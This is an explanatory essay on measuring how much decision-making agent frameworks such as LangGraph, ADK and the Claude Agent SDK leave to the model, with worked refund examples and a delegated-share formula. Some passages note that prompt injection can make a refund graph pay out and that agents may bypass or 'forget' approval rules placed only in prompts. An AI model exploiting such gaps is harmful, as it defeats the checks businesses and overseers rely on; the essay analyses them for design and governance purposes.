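# How to measure how much decision-making agent frameworks leave to the model

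## How agent software works and who writes its control flow

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in several steps, with a language model choosing at least some of them. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it sends it instructions, reads its output, and carries out the actions the text specifies, such as searching the web or editing a file. Developers write this software from scratch or build it with an agent framework such as LangGraph or AutoGen, which is a library of ready-made parts.

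At many points in a task, the work could continue in more than one way. An agent fixing a bug could open another file, run the tests, or stop and report the bug fixed. A developer may have already made that choice with a rule in the code. Otherwise, the model or a person makes it during the run. Systems divide these decisions very differently, even when they use the same model. The delegated share is the fraction that the model makes. Measuring it means finding the points where the work could branch and identifying who chose the branch each time. Determining whether a choice made any difference is a separate task that requires experiments.

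A user can change how much they leave to the agent without changing the developer's code, for example by switching off the prompts that ask for approval before each edit.

### Model calls, tools and the harness

A language model continues text. In an example from *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021), a model given the words "I went to the" might add "coffee shop". The input text is the prompt, and one exchange of input and output is a model call. A prompt can carry instructions. If it asks for a French translation of "Do you like the weather?", the most plausible continuation is the translation. The model retains nothing between calls, so the software has to put anything that matters from earlier steps back into the prompt.

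A tool is a function in ordinary software, such as a web search or a command line, that the model can select by name but does not run itself. In an example from OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), a user asks about the weather in Boston, and the model outputs structured text that names a function, get_current_weather, and fills in the place. The programmer Simon Willison explained in a blog note on the announcement, also titled *Function calling and other API updates*, that the developer's code runs the function and passes the result back to the model. The model can then answer the user because the weather report is in its prompt.

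*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which some authors call a "scaffold". The harness is everything except the model, including the loop that keeps the work going, the tools, the memory, the permission checks and the code that coordinates several agents. The smallest harness in the study, mini-SWE-agent, has roughly 100 lines of code and a command line as its only tool, while OpenAI's Codex has about 1.1 million lines. A harness's size is a poor guide to how much the model decides, because most of the extra code in the large ones handles things like safety and the user interface.

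*Confucius Code Agent* (2025) prints the core of its harness in under twenty lines, which show how text becomes action. The harness sends the model its standing instructions and the memory of the run so far, then searches the output for requests in an agreed format. Some models produce structured tool calls and others write commands between tags, and the harness converts both into the same internal list of actions. It carries out each action and adds the result or the error message to memory. Then it calls the model again, until the work is complete or the loop reaches its maximum number of rounds. Text that the harness doesn't recognise as a request, such as "I should run the tests", has no effect outside the conversation.

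A trace records, in order, the model calls, tool calls, results, approvals and errors of one such run. Users of a research agent built by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, complained that it missed obvious information. Without a trace, the engineers could not tell whether the agent was writing bad search queries, choosing poor sources or running into broken tools. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, reports that full tracing let them diagnose the failures.

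### Control flow

Control flow is the order in which a program carries out its instructions, including the tests that send it one way or another. A thermostat needs three lines of it:

1. Read the room temperature.
2. If it is below 18 degrees, turn the heating on.
3. Otherwise, turn the heating off.

Anyone who reads these lines knows everything the program can do and, given a temperature, which of the two things it will do.

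Suppose the developer replaces the test in line 2 with a model call to decide whether the room feels too cold for the people in it. The developer still wrote both branches, and a reader can still see that there are only two, but can no longer tell from the code which one the program will take on a given evening.

Suppose the developer deletes the three lines and gives the model three tools (read the temperature, heating on, heating off) inside a loop that runs until the model signals that it has finished. The model might read the temperature once or forty times, or turn the heating off and then on again. The code defines the tools and the loop, but the order of events appears only in the trace.

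### How the designs accumulated

The earliest of these designs is the pipeline of prompts. In October 2021 Wu and colleagues proposed breaking a task into steps, each with its own model call, and feeding the output of one step into the prompt of the next. One of their chains rewrites blunt feedback on a presentation. The first prompt extracts the separate problems, the second suggests fixes for each, and the third composes a friendly paragraph. Twenty people tried the method and got better results with it about 82% of the time. People set the order of the steps in these chains, but the building blocks included a classification step, which Wu and colleagues recommended for branching. For example, a chatbot could first classify a question by type and then answer accordingly, so the model's label would determine which path the program followed.

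A year later Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, let the model choose the order. Their model alternates between writing a thought and writing an action, and the software returns an observation after each action. For questions that need several Wikipedia look-ups, the model had only three actions: search for a page, look up a string on it, and finish with an answer. Six worked examples in the prompt were enough to teach the pattern for one set of questions, and three for another. The software limited the model to seven steps on the first set and five on the second. In one variant, if the model had not answered by then, the system fell back on a majority vote among answers that the model had reasoned out without looking anything up. A step count triggers this switch, so by a stricter reckoning the code decides when to change methods, although Yao and colleagues describe the model as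 deciding. Authors' descriptions of who decides are therefore worth checking against the mechanism.

On 13 June 2023 OpenAI released versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with native tool calling, meaning it had trained them to recognise when a function would help and to output a request in the right format. Willison called this effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern. That seems right, because native tool calling made the requests more reliable but divided decisions between the model and the code in about the same way as ReAct.

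Model-written code changed the division more. Researchers had models writing programs for robots by 2022, and in February 2024 Wang, Chen and colleagues made Python the general format for an agent's actions in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*. The model writes a small program, the harness executes it, and the output goes into the next prompt. The model can write a loop to run the same sequence of tools on every item in a list in one action. On 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, the best model they tested succeeded 74.4% of the time with code and 53.7% with requests in plain text. It averaged 5.5 turns with code and 7.7 with text. Counting turns misses many of the model's decisions, however, because each turn can contain many "if" tests and loops that the model wrote.

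Models also began to start other models. Auto-GPT, a popular experiment of 2023, offered the model a "start_agent" command alongside web search; *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reproduces the list of commands. The model supplied a name, a short task description and a prompt to create a subagent, which is a separate model session with its own instructions. In September of that year, *AutoAgents* (2023) had three predefined agents discuss each task and draft a team of specialists for it. Anthropic's research system lets a lead agent decide how many subagents to start, and early versions sometimes started 50 for a simple query. The engineers responded by adding guidance to the prompt, which suggests one agent for simple fact-finding and perhaps more than ten for complex research. The model can still depart from this guidance, as it could not from a limit in the code.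 In *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the lead model chooses the instruction, context, tools and underlying model for every subagent it creates.

None of these designs replaced the earlier ones, so a system's date is weak evidence of how much it delegates to the model. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that 11 of them combine several kinds of loop. One of the 13, Agentless, is a fixed pipeline of ten stages. Barbaste and colleagues found variations of the ReAct loop in all eleven of their systems, as of mid-2026, often with subagents or model-written code added. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) compares Codex, OpenCode and a small research prototype, Ark, all of which use a plain "while" loop in which the model picks the next tool. Outside coding, the survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence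 (AI)* (2026) describes many production systems moving toward more developer control, from open-ended conversations among agents to workflow graphs, in which a developer draws the permitted transitions and the model makes local decisions between them.

### Workflows and agents

The best-known attempt to sort these designs is Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024. In a workflow, models and tools run through "predefined code paths". In an agent, the model directs its own process and its own use of tools. Anthropic offers the distinction as design advice, recommending workflows where a task is well defined and predictability matters, and agents where nobody can foresee the number of steps. It works well enough for that purpose. As a measurement it puts very different systems in the same box, as Anthropic's own catalogue of patterns makes plain:

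| Pattern | Anthropic's label | What the model selects | What the developer's code fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt chaining | Workflow | Nothing about the order | Every step, and any checks between steps |
| Routing, with a model doing the sorting | Workflow | One of several prepared paths | The paths |
| Evaluator and optimizer | Workflow | In some versions, whether to go another round | The two roles and the loop between them |
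| Orchestrator and workers | Workflow | The subtasks | The two roles |
| Tool-calling loop | Agent | Each next action and, usually, when to stop | The tools and often a maximum number of rounds |

Prompt chains and orchestrators share a label, but a prompt chain gives the model no choice of path. An orchestrator invents subtasks that no developer listed, so it is much closer to an agent than to a prompt chain. Anthropic's labeling also changed six months later, when it said its research system followed the orchestrator-worker pattern and called it a multi-agent system.

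Rombaut sorts 13 agents by asking "Who decides what happens next?" The answer can be the user, the scaffold or the model. Nine agents fall clearly under the model. In Aider, the user chooses the files and the model has no tools to call. Prometheus doesn't fit neatly into any category, because the model picks the tools within each stage while the developer's code controls the moves between stages. Rombaut puts AutoCodeRover under "scaffold" even though its model chooses searches over many turns within a stage. Rombaut concludes that positions on a spectrum describe these systems better than types do.

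Microsoft also uses a spectrum in the documentation for its Agent Framework, running from "model decides everything" to "code decides everything", and places most real applications somewhere in the middle. Its list of separate questions is more useful for measurement: who picks the next subtask, who decides whether to involve another agent, who decides when to ask a human, and what happens after a partial failure. The answers can differ within one system, and a single position on the spectrum hides those differences. Measuring that position also requires defining what to count.

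### Who needs the measurement

Developers need to know who writes the control flow so they can predict what a system will do and what it will cost. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026), a paper on translating old business software, cites earlier work in which small variations in a model's output led runs to take different steps. Anthropic saw the same with identical prompts, where one agent might search three sources and another ten. A fixed pipeline's text also varies between runs, but the program follows the same steps each time, which makes it far easier to budget for and test.

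An agent's risk depends on more than the share of decisions delegated to the model. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, has a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, which ties risk to the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions as well as its autonomy. An agent that makes every decision but can only read Wikipedia is probably less worrying than a pipeline that lets the model decide only whether to send a payment. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, IMDA advises organisations to define procedures that the agent must follow, instead of letting it define every step. To check whether they have done this, organisations need to find out whether the procedure is written in code or in the prompt. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that an updated version of the framework distinguishes rule-based controls from controls that rely on a model or a prompt. A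 procedure in the prompt is of the second kind, because it works only if the model follows it.

Assigning responsibility is a harder use of these measurements. The same update, by Baker McKenzie's account, separates the duties of platform providers from those of the developers who build applications. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* that measuring autonomy helps to allocate accountability between users and developers. If an agent deletes the wrong database, it matters whether a rule in the code called for the deletion, the model chose it from the available tools, or the user approved it. A good trace can show which of these happened but not who is liable, since a developer who left the choice to the model may still have to answer for doing so.

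All of these uses raise the practical question of whether you can predict what the system will do by reading the developer's code. Cihon and colleagues favour reading code where possible, because it is inexpensive, scales to many systems and carries no danger of the agent doing harm during the test. They concede that it misses behaviour that emerges only in use. Rombaut, conversely, criticises studies that rely on traces alone, because a short successful run might reflect a clever search strategy or merely a low step limit, and you cannot tell which from the trace. The code is enough to predict what the three-line thermostat will do. Once the model has tools and a loop, you can still find the outer limits in the code, namely the list of possible actions and the point at which the harness will stop the run. If one of those tools executes any program the model writes, even the list of possible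 actions is open-ended, and the remaining limits are those of the machine and the permissions around it.

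## Deciding what counts as a branch and who made it

A branching decision is the selection of one continuation at a point where the software allowed at least two. If the harness would have run a web search on request, searching was an option, even if no sensible agent would have searched.

Most of what a model writes doesn't affect what the program does next. A summary for the user involves hundreds of word choices, and none of them changes the program's next step. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a test for identifying, in source code, the outputs that do matter to the program. An output is "decision-relevant" if it determines which operations run next, or if the program executes it as code. They examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a model, split the replies into 917 separate outputs, and followed each output to the code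 that uses it. By this test, 48% of the outputs were decision-relevant.

You can't tell from what the developer asked for whether an output can steer the program. Weng and colleagues found that 35% of the free-form writing in their sample also reached control flow or execution. For example, when the model names a file in a reply, Aider adds that file to the chat, so even a passing mention is a decision. The test shows only that an output can steer the program, not that it did so in any particular run.

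### What to record

For each decision, it helps to write down its type, who selected, how many options there were, and who could have blocked the result.

Seven types of branch cover most agent software: taking the next step, picking a tool, filling in the tool's arguments, retrying after a failure, stopping, starting another agent, and asking a person.

The selector is the developer's code, the model or a person, and it can change from run to run at the same line of code. STORM, a research agent in the sample, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests a "Yes." or a "No." with a reason. The code then checks only whether the reply starts with "No", so any other reply lets the topic through, including a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer. The model selects the branch when it replies "No.", but the developer's default selects it when the code doesn't recognise the reply.

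The width of a decision is the number of options the selector can choose from. STORM's check has two options, however much the model writes. A model with twelve tools has at least twelve options, and a model that can type any command into a terminal has no practical limit on its options.

A veto blocks a continuation without choosing another. A user who can only accept or refuse a proposed edit has a veto. If the user instead picks one of three proposed edits, the user is the selector. Code can also have a veto, such as when a harness blocks access to files outside the project folder.

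Arguments are the hardest type to handle. Choosing the payment tool is one decision, but the amount and the account may matter far more, and free text has no list of alternatives to count. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) treats the choice among a defined set of tools and control actions as one problem, and leaves open-ended arguments and text to a stronger model. Applying the same distinction to measurement suggests recording every argument but including only those chosen from a short list of values in the main count.

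### Counting with a small action set

Decisions are easiest to count when the harness offers the same few actions at every step. *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses five actions: respond, retrieve, call a tool, verify and stop. A run of four steps then contains four decisions with five options each. This count excludes the content of search queries and answers.

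The decision to stop is easy to leave off such a list because nothing visible happens, but it can have a large effect on token use. On 200 questions that require combining several facts, removing the control over stopping more than doubled the average number of tokens (the chunks of text that models process), from about 1,270 to 2,720. The score for answer quality rose only from 0.24 to 0.26 on a scale of 0 to 1.

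The design also shows that a decision can have a mixed selector. At each step the model estimates the gain from each action and its uncertainty about whether the evidence suffices. Ordinary code subtracts weighted penalties for cost, uncertainty and repetition, then takes the action with the highest score. Suppose the model estimates a gain of 0.7 from another search and 0.4 from stopping, the search has a step cost of 0.5, and all other terms are zero. With a cost weight of 0.2, the search scores 0.6 and goes ahead. With a weight of 0.8, it scores 0.3 and the run stops. The model's estimates are the same in both cases, so crediting either the model or the code alone would be arbitrary. A reasonable fix is to mark the decision as mixed and calculate the final share twice, counting mixed decisions first as the model's and then as the code's.

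The controller has a tidy action set but performed worse than a plain ReAct loop, scoring 0.24 against 0.27 and using more than twice as many tokens. Its advantage is that an operator can look up why it continued or stopped.

A step limit in the code can also end a run, both in this controller and in the loop that *LLM-as-Code* (2026) describes for open-ended tasks. The record should show whether the limit ended each run.

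### Code or model, person or model

People who ask how autonomous an agent is may want to know how decisions are divided between the developer's code and the model, or how much the system does without the user's involvement.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) measures the second. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, and sets out five levels, each named after the user's role.

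| Level | User's role | What the user does | Example, as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point | OpenAI Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, but can't take over directly | Gemini Deep Research |
| L4 | Approver | Resolves blockers and signs off on consequential actions | Devin |
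| L5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and holds an emergency off switch | Voyager |

One imaginary agent illustrates the levels, with its model, its tools and the user's request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI) kept the same throughout. At L1 the user opens a search engine and the agent suggests queries. At L3 the agent drafts a plan and the user sends back changes. At L4 the agent asks the user only for things like a missing access key or approval of the proposed report format, and at L5 it just delivers the report. Since only the user's role changes, the level is a design decision and not a consequence of the model's capabilities.

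These levels give very little information about who wrote the control flow. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied them to 30 widely used agents, 13 of them business platforms on which customers build their own. Eight of those platforms let the customer lay out the workflow on a visual canvas, setting triggers and actions by hand. Agents from six of the 30 products often run at L3 to L5 once deployed, triggered by an event such as a new email, with nobody involved during the task. A customer could draw every branch on the canvas, leaving the model nothing to select, and still have an L5 agent. A coding agent whose model chooses every step would have a low level if it had to ask the user before each one.

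*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) combines user input and developer code in one scale, with less of both at higher levels. A column headed "Who's in Control?" divides control between "human" and "system". For a multi-step agent, the human controls which functions exist, and the system controls which to run, when and how. But the human here is the developer, who chose the functions before the run began, and the user may have no control at all. The canvas-built agent also has no obvious place on the scale. The merged scale is good enough for the paper's argument about the risk of people ceding control, but it is too coarse for working out who made a decision.

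Measuring the user's involvement requires more than source code. Feng and colleagues object that inspecting code, as Cihon and colleagues propose, misses how the user and the agent interact. They suggest an "assisted evaluation," in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and testers then add user involvement round by round until it passes a set threshold. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its autonomy level. This is hard to reconcile with their view that autonomy is separate from capability, because an agent would move up a level just by getting better at the tasks, or if the testers picked easier ones. Logging how often a real user steps in seems closer to their definition.

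### What the published scales count

The best-known scale for the division between code and model is probably the one in *What are agents?*, from the documentation for Hugging Face's agent framework, smolagents. It defines agency as the influence of the model's output on the program's workflow and rates it from zero to three stars, with a line of example code for each level. Harrison Chase of LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, has published two similar lists. The first, in *OpenAI's Bet on a Cognitive Architecture* (2023), has five levels, from a single model call to an agent. The second, in *What is a "cognitive architecture"?* (2024), adds plain code at the bottom and redefines the top level.

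| Design | Hugging Face | Chase, November 2023 | Chase, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls in a fixed order | No stars | Chain | Chain |
| Model picks one of several paths | One star | Router | Router |
| Model routes, in a loop, between steps the developer connected | Two stars | State machine | State machine |
| Model picks from a fixed list of tools until it stops | Two stars | Agent | State machine, going by the definition |
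| Model writes code or defines its own tools | Three stars | Agent | Autonomous agent |

Hugging Face looks at what kind of programming construct the model's output controls, which can be an "if" test, a function call, a loop, another agent or new code. Chase instead looks at who sets the options. The developer's code lists the permitted moves in a state machine, while the model determines them in an agent.

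How a plain tool-calling loop is classified depends heavily on the wording. In 2023 it was the standard example of an agent. By July 2024, the top level required a system that starts to decide which steps are available, by changing its own prompts, tools or code. A loop with a fixed list of tools doesn't do that, so it appears to drop a level even though the loop itself hasn't changed.

None of the three scales counts how often the model decides. A program with one model-controlled switch and fifty "if" tests written by the developer is a router, and so is a program with only the switch. The model makes one of the 51 branching decisions in the first program and the only one in the second.

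### The delegated share

The delegated share puts that difference into a number:

D = M / N

Of the N branching decisions counted, the model makes M, the developer's code makes C, and people make P, so M + C + P = N. The same record also gives a rough figure for the user's side, (M + C) / N, which is the share of decisions that no person made during the run. For the canvas-built agent whose model selects nothing, D is 0 and (M + C) / N is 1.

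N can mean all the branches in the program or only those that runs reach, and the choice can change the result greatly. In *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to play bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games. They report what share of its decision modules run on code, on small fitted models or on a language model, and warn that these are shares of modules, not of decisions. During play, the language model acting as judge handled about one in eleven of the early actions other than messages, and almost none after the 90th of 725 revisions. Optional modules for it remained in the program, so counting modules would overstate its role in the later games.

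In a constructed example of the calculation, a customer emails a shop to ask for a refund. Handling the request involves five branches. The list of branches comes from the task, not from any one program, so that N, the number of branches, is the same for different designs.

| Branch | Type | Options | Selector in a fixed pipeline | Selector in a tool-calling loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the customer for more? | Ask a person | Ask, or go on | Code: is the order number missing? | Model |
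| Does the policy allow the refund? | Next step | Allow, or refuse | Model | Model |
| Is approval necessary? | Ask a person | Ask a manager if the refund is above $100, or pay | Code | Code |
| Retry a failed payment? | Retry | Retry, or give up | Code: up to three attempts | Model |
| Stop? | Stop | Close the case, or go on | Code: has the last step finished? | Model |

In the pipeline, the model only judges whether the policy allows the refund, so D is 1/5, or 20%. In the loop, the model makes every decision except the one about approval, which the harness makes by holding any payment above $100, so D is 4/5, or 80%. The shop may use the same model and refund policy in both.

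The list omits the manager's answer because it works as a veto on the payment. Someone could reasonably count it as a sixth branch, selected by a person, which would lower the shares to 1/6 and 4/6. A delegated share is therefore hard to interpret without its list of branches, and shares from different lists aren't comparable.

The simple share also treats asking for an order number as equal to deciding who gets the money. Weights can correct for that:

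D_w = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_N m_N) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)

Here w is the weight of each decision, and m is 1 if the model made it and 0 otherwise. Suppose mistakes about the policy and the approval each have a weight of 5, a mistaken retry has a weight of 3 because the customer might get the money twice, and mistakes in the other two decisions have a weight of 1 each. The pipeline's share rises from 20% to 5/15, or 33%, because the one decision it delegates is among the two with the highest weight. The loop's share falls from 80% to 10/15, or 67%.

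The weights can be based on risk tiers like those in a case study from IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Dayos, a company, scored every type of IT support ticket for severity, reversibility and whether human review was feasible. The lowest tier, which includes password resets, makes up 60% of tickets, and the agent handles these without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval before the agent acts, and the agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. If each ticket counts as one decision and the tiers get weights of, say, 1, 3 and 10, the share that the agent handles without an engineer falls from 60% to 24%. Different weights would give a different figure, so the unweighted share should be reported alongside the weighted one.

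### When the rule is in the prompt

Suppose the shop's developer deletes the check that holds large payments and writes in the prompt instead: "Ask a manager before refunding more than $100." The policy is the same, and a person still wrote the branch, but the model now has to notice that the rule applies, interpret it, and act on it. If a customer wants $60 back for one item and $55 for another from the same order, the model decides whether that is one refund above the limit or two below it. Code would treat this case the same way every time, though possibly badly.

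Weng and colleagues rank such rules by what it takes to break them. A "prompt-only" rule fails whenever the model makes a mistake or other text in the prompt leads it to do something else. A "code-checked" rule, like the original hold on large payments, fails only if the check has a bug. A "capability-bound" rule can't fail, because the system has no way to break it, as when the payment tool cannot send more than $100.

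In the 40 agents, 67% of the constraints that developers placed in the request to the model were prompt-only. Some have to be, since no code can check whether a model has followed an instruction to reason carefully. But code could have checked 268 of the prompt-only constraints across all stages, because they concerned form. For example, the financial agent TradingAgents asks its model for at most eight market indicators with exact names, then checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

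A case study by IMDA on an agent called OpenClaw recommends enforcing human approval through the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule in its prompt. Only experiments can show how often a given model does so.

A person writes such a rule and the model applies it, so the record needs "author" and "executor" columns instead of the single "selector" column. The author is whoever wrote the branch, meaning the options and any rule for choosing between them. The executor is whatever applies the rule, or makes the choice if there is no rule.

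| Author | Executor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Code | The harness holds any payment above $100 |
| Developer | Model | The prompt tells the model to ask a manager above $100 |
| Developer | Person | A screen asks the manager to approve or refuse |
| User | Model | "Check with me before you contact the customer" |
| Model | Model | The model decides, without any rule, to retry a payment |
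| Model | Code | The model writes a program with an "if" test, and the harness runs it |

In the refund loop, the shop's staff wrote the refund policy and the approval rule, but nobody wrote rules for asking the customer, retrying or stopping. The model is therefore the author of three of the five branches and the executor of four, since code executes the approval rule. If the approval rule moves from the code into the prompt, the model is still the author of three branches but becomes the executor of all five. Counting only who wrote the rules would miss this change, even though it removes the shop's only hard limit on payments.

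The last row of the table causes the opposite problem. Ordinary code executes the test, exactly and every time, but no developer wrote the test or could have read it before the run. If the table had only an executor column, this test would look the same as a rule a developer wrote.

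## Where the branches lie in pipelines, graphs and tool-calling loops

When a developer writes the orchestration code in advance, you can find most of the branches by reading the code. Framework vendors publish short example programs that are good for practicing this. The pseudocode versions below mark each branch with a comment that names its selector.

### A fixed pipeline

LangChain's *Workflows and agents* demonstrates prompt chaining with a program that writes a joke and then improves it twice.

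```
joke = model("Write a short joke about cats")

# branch 1: improve the joke, or end (code)
if joke contains "?" or "!":
    joke = model("Make this funnier with wordplay: " + joke)
    joke = model("Add a surprising twist: " + joke)

return joke
```

The program has one branch, which checks for a punchline by looking for a question mark or an exclamation mark. If the joke has neither, the run ends. The joke's wording determines which steps run next, so it is decision-relevant by Weng and colleagues' test, but the selector is still the code. A rule written by the developer determines whether the program improves the joke or stops, and the prompt doesn't offer the model that choice.

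In STORM's topic check, by contrast, the model is prompted for a verdict and the code only looks it up. A workable rule is to credit the model with a decision if its output names one of the options, and the code if a developer's rule derives the option from something else in the text. By that rule, the model makes none of the joke pipeline's branching decisions.

### A workflow graph with a conditional connection

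A workflow graph consists of nodes, which do the work, and edges, which determine what runs next. In LangChain's *Graph API*, a normal edge always leads to the same node, while a conditional edge runs a function that returns the name of the next one. The function is ordinary code, but it can read a label that a model produced. LangChain's routing example makes the model return "poem", "story" or "joke", and the function passes the request to the matching node. The developer provided only these three routes, so the model has to choose one of them even when someone asks for a recipe.

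Google offers an example with more at stake. Google's *Why we built ADK 2.0*, a post about its Agent Development Kit (ADK), builds a refund process as a graph:

```
history = fetch_purchase_history()

# branch 1: read the refund policy, or answer without it (model)
verdict = model("Is the customer eligible? Answer true or false.",
                tool: get_policy)

# branch 2: refund, or close the ticket (model, from two options)
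if "true" appears in verdict:
    issue_refund()
    # branch 3: send the email, or finish without sending it (model)
    model("Draft a confirmation email and send it.", tool: send_email)

close_ticket()
```

A diagram of this graph would show only branch 2. The other two are inside nodes, where the model has a tool and is told to use it but can reply without it. ADK's Go version returns an error if a node makes more than one routing decision each time it runs, according to the package reference on pkg.go.dev, so these decisions are easy to count. Tool calls within a node need a separate count.

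Google's routing function looks for "true" anywhere in the reply, so if the model ignores the requested format and writes "It is not true that this customer qualifies", the code issues the refund. Google describes the graph as the same logic as its earlier prompt, but the two seem to handle failed claims differently. The prompt tells an agent to email the customer after the refund step and seems to mean every customer. In the graph, a customer whose claim fails gets no email, because the false route goes straight to closing the ticket.

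Google argues that the graph also limits prompt injection (input text meant to give the model new instructions) because the graph contains no route to an unauthorised action. That holds for actions outside the graph, but if a customer's message causes the model to output "true", the refund still goes out.

Graphs can also contain loops, and the important branch in a loop is the one that ends it. In another LangChain example, one model call writes a joke and another grades it "funny" or "not funny", and the program repeats until the grade is "funny". The example sets no limit on attempts, so LangGraph's default limit of 25 "super-steps" applies. A super-step is one round of execution, and nodes that run in parallel share it. Each attempt takes two super-steps, so the run fails with an error after about twelve rejected jokes.

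Google's *Loop template workflow agent* describes the execution of its LoopAgent as "not controlled by an AI model", which is accurate for the order of the steps but not for when the loop stops. In Google's example, a critic model reviews a short story and replies "No major issues found." when the story is good enough. A second model then has instructions to call a tool named exit_loop. The code caps the loop at five rounds. Within that limit, the models' outputs determine when the loop stops, and it continues if the second model fails to call exit_loop. LoopAgent has no stop rule of its own, so a developer has to supply a maximum number of rounds or an exit signal.

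### A tool-calling loop

Google's post also builds the refund process as an open agent, with five tools and a five-step procedure in the prompt. The harness for such an agent looks much the same in every framework:

```
messages = [instructions, customer's request]
repeat:
    # branch 1: cut the run off, or continue (code)
    if turns used = limit: return "stopped"

    reply = model(messages, tools)

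    # branch 2: stop, or go on (model)
    if reply contains no tool calls: return reply

    # branch 3: which tools to call, and how many times (model)
    for each tool call in reply:
        # branch 4: run the call, or refuse it (code or a person, as a veto)
        if permitted(call): add the result of run(call) to messages
        else: add "refused" to messages
```

The model ends the run by replying without a tool call. OpenAI's *Running agents* defines a reply as final if it contains text of the type the developer requires and no tool calls. If plain text is acceptable, a model that writes "I'll issue the refund now" but omits the call ends the run, and the trace will show a normal finish.

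Google's five-step procedure is to fetch the purchase history, check the policy, issue the refund, send the email and close the ticket. In the loop, the model decides whether and when to take each step, so it controls five out of five. In the graph, code always fetches the history and closes the ticket, so the model controls three out of five. If only the branches that remain in the graph were counted, instead of those in the task, the model would get three out of three, the same 100% as in the loop.

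### Controls that stay in the code

Code keeps a good deal of influence even when the model chooses every step. Most of the controls in the code block an action or end the run, and only a few select what happens next.

The tool list, set before the run begins, limits which tools the model can choose at each decision. Google's refund agent has five tools and can't use any others, whatever the prompt. The Claude Agent SDK, which lets developers build on the loop that runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a setting whose name can mislead, `allowed_tools`. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* explains that tools on this list run without asking for permission, while unlisted tools remain available but need approval. The `disallowed_tools` setting blocks tools outright.

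Permission rules and most hooks are vetoes. A hook is a function that the harness runs at a set point, such as just before a tool call. If it blocks the call, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries something else, so the model still makes the next choice. A hook can also rewrite a call. If the model calls a tool to delete one folder and the hook substitutes another, the code has selected the action, and the decision should be counted as the code's.

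In plan mode, Claude can explore the files and propose changes, but every edit has to go through the application's approval function, which can veto it. The model still chooses which files to read and decides when the plan is ready. Plan mode therefore restricts what a run can do much more than it reduces the share of decisions left to the model.

Turn and cost limits only end a run. The Claude Agent SDK sets neither by default. In Anthropic's example of a full session, the model gets a request to fix some failing tests:

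1. It runs the tests and sees three failures.
2. It reads two files.
3. It edits one file and runs the tests again, and they all pass.
4. It replies that the bug is fixed.

The model made six decisions in this run, choosing five tool calls and then choosing to stop. The run took three tool-using turns and a final reply. A limit of two tool-using turns would have ended it before the edit.

Different frameworks count different things, so a limit of 50 in one isn't comparable to a limit of 50 in another. A developer posting as nirgi, in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, had set LangGraph's limit to 50 and was puzzled that a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls had finished normally. A reply in the thread worked out that the run had used only about 33 to 35 super-steps, because tool calls that run in parallel share one. It also gave a formula for the largest number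 of model calls, N, that fits under a limit:

N ≤ (R − s) / (h + 2)

Here R is the limit, s is the number of hooks that run once at the start or end, and h is the number that run before or after every model call. A limit of 50 with no hooks allows 25 model calls. Adding one hook before each call and one after it cuts that to 12, even if the hooks only write to a log. A developer can thus halve the maximum run length without meaning to change who decides.

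Code can also end a run when it detects repetition. Hugging Face's *Workflow vs. Agent* gives the example rule "if the same tool fails 3×, stop" and still classes the system that uses it as an agent. This is fair, because the rule does nothing in most runs. The repetition penalty in Liu and colleagues' controller, by contrast, is part of the selection, because it can change which action the code picks.

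Retries are a clearer case of code selecting a branch. LangChain's *Prebuilt middleware* includes an add-on that repeats a failed tool call up to two times by default, with a delay between attempts. If the last attempt fails, the model receives the error and decides what to do. One failure can therefore involve two decisions by the code and then one by the model. Other add-ons switch to a backup model when the main one fails. In the Claude Agent SDK, code also sets part of the order in which actions run. If the model requests several actions at once, the harness may run read-only actions in parallel, but it runs actions that change files one at a time.

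Trimming the conversation history doesn't choose a branch, but it can influence every later choice. One OpenAI example is a filter that keeps only the last five items of the conversation. Anthropic's harness replaces older messages with a summary when the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is nearly full. Anthropic warns that instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. A rule such as "ask a manager before refunding more than $100" could disappear halfway through a run if it appears only in the opening message. Anthropic recommends putting lasting rules in a file that the harness adds to every request.

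Some vetoes that look like code are made by another model. In LangChain's "auto mode", a decision model blocks risky tool calls, and in the Claude Agent SDK's mode of the same name, a model classifier answers the permission prompts. LangChain also has an add-on in which one model shortens the tool list before it reaches the main model. The record should show that a model makes each judgment, even though the developer chose to install these controls.

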